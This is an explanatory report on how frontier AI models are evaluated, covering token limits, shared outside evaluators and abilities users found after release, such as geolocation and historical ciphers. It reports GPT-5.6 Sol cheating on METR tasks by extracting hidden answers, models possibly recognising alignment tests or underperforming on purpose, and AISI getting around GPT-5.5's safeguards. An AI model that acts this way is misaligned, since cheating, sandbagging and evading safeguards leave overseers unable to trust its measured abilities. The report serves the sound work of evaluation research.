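Limits on computing also lower estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. AISI's estimate for frontier models on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A lab that had seen only the first figure might have underestimated its model's time horizon by a factor of about seven.

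The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. AISI also found that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

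The limit also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over about a year, the trend in time horizons was roughly 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Labs and governments that rely on results from tests with low token limits could therefore expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do.

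### Why the same limit affects models differently

Newer models usually lose more from a low limit. An older model that is stuck gains little from another 10 million tokens, but a newer one may use them to find its mistake and try another approach. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed, with the largest improvements on FrontierMath and the hacking tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that newer models tend to score higher and can use more tokens.

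This is awkward for safety testing, because the labs with the most capable models may underestimate them the most. A low computing limit can also make a new model look about as capable as its predecessor, just as a benchmark's ceiling can.

The difference grows partly because it is measured in hours. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, one recent frontier model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a sixfold increase. The increase at the frontier was sevenfold. The frontier gained many more hours mostly because it started from a higher point.

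Newer models can also be more efficient, which partly protects them from a limit. On four of the six benchmarks, they used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing analogue circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Limiting both to 15 million would probably lower GLM-5.3's score more.

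The effect can also differ between companies. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, raised the number of messages an agent could exchange from 15 to 50. Claude models gained the most, Gemini models improved more moderately, and GPT models tended to level off earlier. A test limited to 15 messages would probably have underestimated all three companies' models, and comparing them on it would have been unfair to Claude.

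Other limits can favour newer models. Splitting one budget across ten attempts helped older models more on all five main benchmarks. Newer models tend to make better use of a single long attempt, so a rule that allows only one attempt lowers their scores less. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six models, but it means that evaluators can't correct a set of low scores by adding the same amount to each.

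### Why evaluators still use fixed budgets

AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track time horizons, although it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. If the limit rose with every new model, it would be hard to tell whether a longer time horizon came from a better model or from more tokens. The low limit also keeps some tasks hard enough that models fail them, which AISI needs in order to measure a time horizon.

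Even this is becoming difficult. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Harder tasks would therefore help more than a different token budget.

A fixed token budget works well for comparing models, but deciding whether a model crosses a threshold depends on what someone could do with it after release. An attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens costs about $10, which almost anyone can afford, and falling prices will make larger budgets affordable too.

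McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range and publishing the whole curve. This would largely remove the conflict, since readers could compare models at 2.5 million tokens and still see how they do at 50 million. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest informative budget by checking when extra computing stops enabling a model to complete new tasks.

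The need for large budgets became even clearer in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol may have lacked the ability or needed more computing or a better scaffold.

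The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. So far, AISI has reported results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other labs' models.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes. TerminalBench's longest time limit is even shorter, at 3.3 hours.

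## What happens when labs use the same outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can catch a lab's mistakes because it uses its own tasks, scaffolds and token budgets. AISI, for example, found that hacking tests often stopped models too early. But few organisations can test frontier models well, so several labs use the same evaluators, and one evaluator's mistakes can affect every lab that uses it.

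### Who tests whom

The table lists six of the main evaluators. All six publish at least some of their results.

| Evaluator | Type of organisation | What it mainly tests | Developers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Long software and AI research tasks | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Deception and deliberate underperformance | Anthropic, OpenAI |
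| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biology | OpenAI |
| Irregular | Company | Hacking | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government body | Hacking and safeguards | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body | Risks to national security | Anthropic, OpenAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic share the most evaluators. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. The twelve that involved the developer all covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without their developers' help.

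Anthropic and OpenAI have also both used Irregular as an outside evaluator. Irregular helped write 23 private hacking challenges for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute. Under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, it tested whether GPT-5 could evade detection, attack a network and find software flaws.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It depends on donations, including some from AISI, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. But the companies METR tests give it a lot of free model access, which they could withdraw.

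AISI and CAISI are publicly funded. CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Labs rarely disclose in their system cards what they paid their other outside testers.

Evaluators' access to models varies from one evaluation to the next. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access with visible reasoning.

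OpenAI has also let Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Apollo used this access when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might block its release. The model answered nearly every question correctly, but in 52% of these attempts its reasoning suggested that it suspected an alignment test. If several labs' models recognise Apollo's tests, the results could wrongly reassure all those labs.

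METR had broader access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure.

METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. These may be real weaknesses, but if METR's tasks or scaffolds failed to bring out these abilities, METR could have underestimated them in all four companies' models. The information about how the companies' staff use the models every day reduces this risk somewhat, because the staff don't work in METR's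 test setup.

### What a shared evaluator can catch

The best argument for a shared evaluator is that it may be better than the labs at drawing out what their models can do. On part of RE-Bench, METR got a much higher score from Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic did. The gap was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between Sonnet 3.6 and its successor. A lab that looked only at its own results would have seen two models of similar, modest ability.

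AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but says there may have been a good reason. It also calls its examples cherry-picked, so this one shows that an evaluator can do much better than a developer but doesn't establish that evaluators usually do.

Testing several labs' models should help an evaluator improve, but confidentiality limits how quickly it can use what it learns. Under the rules that METR (2026) describes, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it only by codename. If they find that one lab's model does much better with a certain tool, colleagues testing another lab's model may not hear about it.

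A shared evaluator also makes it easier to compare labs' models. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only a hard subset, so a difference between their scores could come from the choice of tasks. METR gives every model the same tasks and scores them the same way. If a lab's own tests suggest its model is far behind a rival's, but METR finds the two about equal, the lab has reason to check its tests.

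Outside tests can also reveal something that a lab's summary figures don't show. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos 5.1 roughly on trend with the company's other recent models. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and METR considered this consistent with an above-trend increase in some skills that matter for AI research.

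METR was cautious about the result because Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 also remained below expert level on two tests that required more judgement. METR therefore concluded, like Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

Evaluators can check a lab's reasoning as well as its scores. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

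### Adding an evaluator or replacing a lab's own tests

Suppose four labs have models with the same dangerous ability. Each lab's own tests have a 30% chance of missing it, and a shared evaluator has only a 10% chance. If all these misses are independent, the labs' own tests all miss the ability with probability:

0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

If the labs stop testing for the ability themselves and rely on the evaluator, one mistake by the evaluator misleads all four, so they all miss the ability 10% of the time. If they keep their own tests and add the evaluator, all five sets of tests have to fail:

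0.1 × 0.3⁴ = 0.00081, or about 0.08%

| Who tests the models | Chance that a given lab misses the ability | Chance that all four labs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab, on its own | 30% | 0.8% |
| The shared evaluator only | 10% | 10% |
| Each lab and the shared evaluator | 3% | 0.08% |
| A different outside evaluator for each lab, and nobody else | 10% | 0.01% |

A joint miss becomes about 12 times as likely if a shared evaluator replaces the labs' own tests, but a tenth as likely if it supplements them. The last row shows that the danger comes from sharing an evaluator, not from using outside evaluators.

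Each lab would still see replacing its own tests as an improvement, because its chance of missing the ability would fall from 30% to 10%. A lab that considered only its own model could therefore make a reasonable decision that makes it more likely that all the labs miss the ability.

The 0.08% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which fails if some abilities are hard for everyone to detect. In the worst case, the evaluator misses every ability that all four labs miss, and the joint risk stays at 0.8%. Adding an evaluator can't raise the joint risk above that as long as the labs' own tests don't get worse and the labs act on whatever either set of tests finds.

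But labs might put less effort into their own tests once they have a good evaluator. If each lab's chance of missing the ability rose from 30% to about 53%, the chance of them all missing it would be back at 0.8%, even if all the misses were independent.

Outside evaluators mostly seem to supplement the labs' own tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and OpenAI reports many tests of its own. But a lab can run a test itself and still depend on an outside organisation for the questions, the scaffold or the scoring.

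### How one evaluator's choices reach several labs

Anthropic used three automated tests to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known biological weapon, and SecureBio created or helped create all three. One of them tests whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic thinks the automated scoring may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't work, so it plans to stop using the test.

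In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic was the only developer using that DNA test, so the scoring problem may not have affected other labs. A similar fault in SecureBio's virology questions could affect all four labs that use them. Anthropic also had people test the model by hand and worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on tests related to novel weapons. These additional tests should be less likely to share any fault in SecureBio's questions.

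Google DeepMind similarly relied on METR's work when it tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could do AI research. It ran METR's RE-Bench in METR's scaffold, with few changes. If METR tested the same model with the same tasks and scaffold, the two results would look like separate evidence but would share most of their possible faults.

An evaluator's scoring rules can have an even larger effect on the results. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

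METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. Its usual rule makes sense, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that a model can do the work. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, in which case the 11-hour estimate is too low. METR scores every lab's models by the same rule, so it could lower the estimates for any lab whose models often cheat.

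Evaluators and labs also share software. AISI created Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and xAI used it to test Grok 4. METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect. It has also released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

If Inspect had a bug that stopped slow commands too early, it could lower scores at AISI, METR and xAI at once. Inspect is probably a smaller risk than a shared scaffold, because each organisation can still choose its own tasks, tools and limits. Its code is also public, so many people can find and fix faults. METR retested models after switching to Inspect, which is a good way to check whether new software has changed the results.

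People and methods move between organisations too. Ryan Greenblatt, who got GPT-4o to solve many more ARC-AGI puzzles while at Redwood Research, is now on METR's technical staff. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped write the 2023 review that measured elicitation techniques in terms of training compute, is also on the staff. These moves should make METR better at drawing out what models can do, but they may also make its methods more like those of other organisations.

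Even the standards for judging evaluations come partly from the same evaluators. According to *Careers*, METR contributed to STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used to assess the labs' biology reports. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR invites support for its work with governments and other auditors, which could include helping them run evaluations that METR designs. METR also works with AISI and advises the European AI Office. When a government's findings agree with METR's, shared methods may therefore be part of the reason.

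### When evaluators depend on the labs

The calculation above also assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the labs' mistakes. That assumption is hard to meet when the evaluator gets much of its evidence from the lab. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. If Anthropic had used a poor scaffold for many of those benchmarks, METR would have received scores that were too low.

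METR's own tests and a further source that it couldn't disclose gave it some protection. It had less to rely on with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the cheating had made its main measurement unreliable. METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but because some of it came from OpenAI, METR's agreement with OpenAI is a weaker independent check.

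Labs can also influence what evaluators publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, readers therefore can't conclude that it found nothing worrying.

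OpenAI's guidance to evaluators raises a similar problem. In May 2026, the company asked evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex and said it was giving them specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. A month later, it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for the evaluation of Sol.

The guidance can make an evaluation much stronger. OpenAI knows which tools its models work well with, while an evaluator with two weeks of access may have to find this out by trial and error. Since better elicitation usually raises scores, the guidance also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a model is too weak to need safeguards.

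But an evaluator that follows OpenAI's advice may also repeat OpenAI's mistakes. Suppose OpenAI's tests miss an ability 30% of the time, and an evaluator using its own setup independently misses it 25% of the time. Both then miss it 7.5% of the time. With OpenAI's advice, the evaluator might miss it only 12% of the time, but if OpenAI also misses it in most of those cases, both could miss it 10% of the time. The evaluator would then find the ability more often overall, but would be less likely to find it when OpenAI had missed it.

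The evaluator can avoid most of this cost by using both setups. If its own setup still misses the ability 25% of the time, independently of the rest, all the tests fail together only 2.5% of the time:

0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025

These numbers are invented, and an evaluator's setup will rarely be fully independent of the developer's. But OpenAI presents the Codex run as a minimum, so evaluators can also use other scaffolds. The main obstacle is time, since running every task twice could take up much of a two-week test.

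Evaluators can also use a developer's tools to build something the developer hasn't tried. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a way around them that worked on every harmful hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It then used Codex to build a custom scaffold that applied the method automatically over long tasks.

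## Abilities that users found after release

An outside evaluator may have two weeks with a new model, but after release millions of people can use it for as long as they like, and they sometimes find an ability that its developer never announced. Sometimes only one lab's model had the ability, or a developer had already detected it, so these discoveries don't always mean that several labs missed the same ability. Three well-known examples are working out where a photograph was taken, playing chess and solving old ciphers, of which the last comes closest to being missed by several labs.

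### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and before the end of the month users had noticed that it could often work out where a photograph was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a picture of a fairly nondescript beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

Some people suspected that o3 had cheated, perhaps by reading location data stored in the image file. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to rule this out, mostly by using old personal photographs that had never been online. He removed the stored data and flipped the pictures left to right. o3 correctly identified a picture of a flag among rocks as taken near Gorak Shep in Nepal, and its guess for a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico was about 110 miles off. It failed on a close-up of grass, a student's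 bedroom and a Michigan house that it placed in Minnesota.

Other users had equally mixed results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader describes testing o3 on ten photographs. It placed four within about 3 km and missed the other six by 230 to 10,500 km. The reader noticed that the successes were mostly at tourist sites, which people photograph a lot. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb, since the beach and the Nepalese trail are popular too.

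The comparisons with skilled players were also small. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, who ranks just below the top division of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street photographs. o3 won narrowly on total score, although it guessed better in only two rounds. Alexander thought the pictures were too easy because about half contained signs with place names. On GeoBench, an informal benchmark, the best models scored about as well as professional players.

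Models older than o3 already had much of this ability. On another informal benchmark, DeepGuessr, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as OpenAI's reasoning models, and o1 came first. Google's Gemini did well on both benchmarks and led GeoBench. At least two labs' models therefore had the ability, and o3 probably had it at release, since users found it so soon afterwards.

But OpenAI had already measured a weaker form of this ability. Its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, describes testing whether the model could identify the city in a photograph. The card warns that the ability could reveal the location of people who want to keep it private, but adds that the model usually couldn't get more precise than the city. So the labs didn't all miss this ability, at least in its basic form.

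OpenAI's system card for o3 includes no test of whether the model can work out where a photograph was taken. Its tests with pictures of people measured whether o3 would refuse to identify them or to make unfounded guesses about them, such as what job they have. These tests measure what the model tends to do, so a good score doesn't show how precisely it can locate a photograph. OpenAI may have run other tests without publishing them. If it ran none, it had measured this ability in an earlier model but failed to check how much the ability had improved in o3.

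### The prompt that got too much credit

Piper had also written a very long prompt for o3. Whenever the model guessed wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to the prompt. The finished prompt instructed o3 to list what it could see before interpreting it, consider five candidate regions and look for evidence against its leading guess. Piper reported that the prompt made the guesses much better, and many users who tried it were impressed.

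Nobody seems to have checked the claim properly until 2026. Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* tested o3 on 200 photographs, once with Piper's prompt and once with a basic one. The test also included two newer OpenAI models.

| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, basic prompt | 83 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
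| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, basic prompt | 163 km | 26 of 200 | 74 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, basic prompt | 157 km | 39 of 200 | 77 of 200 | 161 of 200 |

The differences between the two o3 rows are small enough to be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that the long prompt made o3 worse. But if the prompt had helped a lot, the improvement should have shown up in 200 photographs.

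The photographs came from public websites, so o3 may have seen some of them in training, but this would affect both prompts and matters little for comparing them. A better objection is that an automated test with a single message per photograph would probably leave out the second stage of Piper's prompt, in which o3 asks the user for permission and then searches the web for pictures that might disprove its guess. The prompt might still help someone who goes through the whole procedure, although most of the praise for it came from people who had never compared it with anything.

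Goedecke explains that users credited the long prompt for o3's success, when o3 was already good at the task. Asking the model for advice reinforced the mistake, because models readily produce made-up explanations of their own reasoning and tend to confirm that a change helped. Step-by-step prompting, by contrast, earned its reputation because researchers ran the same questions with and without it.

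The comparison with a plain prompt cost only about $15 and took six hours of distracted work. Without it, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that o3 had a large elicitation gap and that a lab using a basic prompt would have underestimated the model.

### Chess in a model that didn't chat

In the older chess case, the way people talked to the model did hide an ability. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a piece of text instead of taking a turn in a conversation. The programmer Grant Slatton had concluded from the chat models that GPT couldn't play chess, but reported within days of the release that the new model played well. Users gave it a game record in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and it wrote the next move.

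Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, then ran hundreds of games between several GPT models and chess programs. Acher estimated the instruct model's rating at about 1,750, the level of a good club player, though it tried to make an illegal move in 16% of games. The chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less reliable, and anyone who had tested only those would have concluded that OpenAI's models could barely play.

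The difference may arise because training a model to chat damages some of what it learned earlier. Or the ability may survive, but a conversation looks so unlike the game records in the training data that the model doesn't use it. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight found some support for the second explanation. GPT-4o, a chat model, played considerably better when it had to write out all the previous moves before choosing its own, which gave it text that looked like a game record.

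The ability probably came from the training data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in a December 2023 paper that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1,800 or higher. Dynomight tested several open models from other developers, found that they played terribly, and suspected that they had been trained on fewer or worse games.

The instruct model had the ability at release, but there is little evidence that another lab's models did. OpenAI had also selected the chess games itself, so it was unlikely to be surprised that a model could play. This case is a clear elicitation gap rather than a joint miss, but it suggests how a joint miss could happen. If several labs test only the chat versions of their models, the chat format could hide the same ability in all of them.

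### The old ciphers of autumn 2026

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), people used AI to solve most of them between mid-September and mid-October 2026. They used general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several from Anthropic, and many had no background in codebreaking.

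One user, a 27-year-old engineer named Carter Church, used Astra to read an encrypted 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Church supplied one prompt and one image, and that Astra finished six hours later. DeepTech's Chinese article *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) says that Astra transcribed a blurry black-and-white scan, analysed the cipher, wrote the programs it needed and compared the result with historical records. Church published the key and a program that reproduces the solution. He spent several evenings going over the solution before asking Tomokiyo to check it.

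Astra needed even less direction to break a 1941 German army message encrypted with Enigma, a machine whose settings determine how it scrambles each letter. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account by the website that published the message. A user, Carter Leffer, had only asked Astra to try the site's unbroken messages. Astra picked the one it considered most promising and guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. It then wrote software to search for machine settings that would turn the repeated name into letters of the encrypted message, and one of those settings made the whole message readable.

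The hardest part may have been finding the right background information. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, points out that Astra seems to have noticed a remark on the website about related messages in a German archive. Frode Weierud, the historian who runs the site, still doesn't know how Astra found two of the archive files it cited, though he doubts they were important to the solution.

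Other solutions were simpler. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes a German radio message from 27 November 1918. Historians already had a list of keys that the Germans had used for such messages. Astra found that one of these keys decrypted the message, although that key was supposed to have come into use only on 9 December. According to the decrypted text, an English cruiser had arrived in Sevastopol and an allied squadron would follow on the 26th. The logbook of HMS Canterbury confirms both.

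Anthropic's models had similar successes. Jaff (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that Fable took 44 minutes to solve a cipher from a 1653 book. The cipher is two lines of 32 numbers each, and the book has 32 numbered paragraphs. Each number gives the position of a word in the matching paragraph, and the first letters of those words spell out a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. Jaff didn't intervene while the model worked, but had encouraged it beforehand and told it to avoid the hardest ciphers. In September another user broke a second Enigma message with Claude Opus 5.

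Fable also offered a less certain reading of a longer cipher by the same author. Nine letters made no sense, and from the 159th number onwards Fable had to count from one page earlier than its rule predicted. A commenter on Schneier on Security (2026) reports that the pages in a surviving copy of the book run without a gap or repeat around that point, so a missing page can't explain the shift. The earlier two-line solution is more convincing because its rule works with almost no adjustment. Readers of Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) asked whether the cipher appears in the original book at all, since Jaff relied on an 1834 edition, but that doubt came from an unsourced statement on Wikipedia.

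### Did the labs miss the ability to solve ciphers?

The ciphers clearly involve more than one lab. Users solved many of them within weeks of Astra's release, so the model almost certainly had the ability from the start. It is much less clear whether a developer had already detected it.

Labs had tested related skills. The hacking puzzles that OpenAI gave o3 in 2025 included a cryptography category, in which some tasks require the model to decrypt a piece of text. By July 2026 Anthropic had used Claude to look for weaknesses in modern encryption, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. A lab that knew its model could do this would have had good reason to expect it to solve older ciphers, even without testing it on any.

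But solving historical ciphers also takes other skills, such as reading bad handwriting, knowing what a general would have written about and finding the right book. Outside researchers had begun to test some of these. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o old encrypted postcards, most of which used simple ciphers that replace each letter with a symbol. They tested reading the postcard separately from solving the cipher, and found that the AI could solve some typical examples. The study appeared in June, three months before the wave of solutions. The later results should have been less surprising to anyone at a lab who was following this research.

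Earlier models may also have lacked most of the ability. Jaff had spent months trying to get other frontier models to solve an important cipher, without a confirmed success. In February 2026, Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana (2026), mentioned that AI had failed on a simple puzzle from a television series. The puzzle was a 36-digit number that gives the word "ENIGMA" when it is split into prime factors and the exponents are read as letters of the alphabet. One failure by an unnamed model is weak evidence, but together with Jaff's experience it suggests that the ability improved quickly in 2026 and that users found it soon afterward.

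Jaff doesn't think other frontier models would necessarily fail on the two-line cipher, because the clue is so simple. Fable's advantage may have been recognising which cipher was worth attempting. In that case, earlier models could have solved some of these ciphers if someone had told them which ones to try. Giving the older models the same ciphers and tools could settle this, although testers would now have to keep the published solutions away from them.

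### Why users find what testers don't

Test teams work from a list of questions that somebody thought worth asking, but users try whatever they care about, and someone's hobby may turn out to be an excellent test. For example, Tomokiyo's list and Weierud's collection of unbroken Enigma messages already contained dozens of hard problems that no lab had to write.

A large number of users will probably find an unusual ability even if each user is very unlikely to try a task that reveals it. Suppose one person in 100,000 would give a model such a task and recognise the success. If people try things independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the ability is about 0.05% for a team of 50 testers, 63% for 100,000 users and more than 99.99% for a million. Real users copy each other, so their attempts aren't independent, but copying also spreads news of a discovery quickly.

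Users also have more time than testers. OpenAI's system card for o3 mentions a biological red-teaming campaign of about a thousand hours, in which testers tried to get the model to give dangerous help. If 100,000 people each try a new model for an hour on its first day, they spend a hundred times as long on it. Most of that time goes to ordinary requests, but some people will keep trying the same hard problem for months, as Jaff did.

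Expertise matters because somebody has to recognise a good answer. Patterson could tell how strong o3's guesses were because he played the game at a high level. Tomokiyo knew which ciphers were still unsolved and could check Church's solution. A lab can hire virologists or hackers for a safety test, but it won't have a specialist in Napoleonic ciphers available.

All three abilities were also easy to check. A person who took a photograph knows where it was taken, the rules of chess determine who won, and a wrong key almost never produces a sensible letter. Breen considers a clear test like these the most important condition for using AI on a historical problem. Astra also examined a book that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee believed to be in the language of angels, and concluded that it was mostly nonsense. That conclusion seems plausible, but nobody can confirm it by finding a key.

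Users are much less likely to discover an ability when success is hard to recognise. If a model gave unusually good advice on growing a virus, a novice wouldn't know that the advice was good, and an expert could confirm it only in a laboratory. Safeguards would also block many of the requests, and anyone who successfully used a model for a crime would have every reason to keep quiet. Users' quick discovery of o3's skill with photographs is therefore no reason to expect them to find a dangerous biological ability just as fast.

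### Successes get reported and failures don't

Anecdotes can also make an ability look much stronger than it is. In Goedecke's test, o3 with the basic prompt placed 58 of 200 photographs within 25 km, or 29%. Suppose that 100 users each try one similar photograph, and that half of those who get such a close guess post about it, compared with one in twenty of the rest. There would be about 14.5 posts about close guesses and 3.6 about other guesses:

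14.5 / (14.5 + 3.6) ≈ 80%

To readers, the model would appear to succeed 80% of the time, when its true success rate is 29%. The posting rates are invented, but o3's result on Piper's beach and its errors of hundreds or thousands of kilometres on six other photographs are consistent with this kind of selective posting.

Tomokiyo's list is better evidence than a collection of impressive posts because he compiled it before the models solved the ciphers. The models have solved most of the ciphers on the list, but some hard ones remain. The list still doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many failed attempts people made on each cipher.

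A cipher's age can also be a misleading sign of its difficulty. Church told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that many such ciphers go unsolved because historians have more important work. This letter stayed unread for 217 years, but by the report's estimate, it could have taken weeks to solve without digital tools. Astra's six hours are still impressive compared with several weeks of skilled work, though much less so than if compared with two centuries.

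Labs also had little reason to look for most of these abilities. A developer with limited time before a release should test whether a model can help someone attack a hospital before testing whether it can play chess. Working out where a photograph was taken is the exception, since a stalker could use that ability, and OpenAI had recognised the danger in 2023. Solving old ciphers is much less worrying, because the Allies broke many Enigma messages during the Second World War, and a model that can break one more may be unable to do anything against modern encryption.

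The discovery of an untested hobby skill is therefore weak evidence about whether a lab missed a dangerous ability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's tests for dangerous abilities are poor. Users would almost certainly find some untested skill either way, perhaps with a probability of 99% if the tests are poor and 95% if they are good. Hearing about such a skill should raise the observer's estimate only from 20% to about 21%. A discovery in an area that the lab had tested, and where it had reported a low score, would be much stronger evidence. Those discoveries are the ones worth collecting, but they are much rarer than stories about hobby skills, such as those involving beaches and chess.

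## Other explanations for the same errors, and errors in the other direction

When several labs have clearly missed the same ability, their shared tests may not be the reason. The labs would also have missed it if nobody had invented the technique that brings it out, if their models were so alike that any test would have missed it in all of them, if every lab ran out of time, or if the models detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. Some abilities are also harder to detect than others, and Eckhardt and Lee showed with their model that this alone is enough to make separate tests fail together.

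These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The labs shared a test or setup | A lab with a different setup and an equally strong model finds the ability |
| The technique didn't exist | Nobody finds the ability, inside or outside the labs, until the technique appears |
| The models are alike | Unrelated tests all miss the ability, in every lab's model |
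| The labs were short of time | Labs that spend longer on testing miss less, even with the same tests |
| The models held back | Scores rise when testers disguise the test as real work and change nothing else |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, a lab that is short of time has more reason to borrow another lab's test than to write its own.

### Techniques that didn't exist yet

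Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power for each answer. A lab can't test a model with a technique that no one has invented yet.

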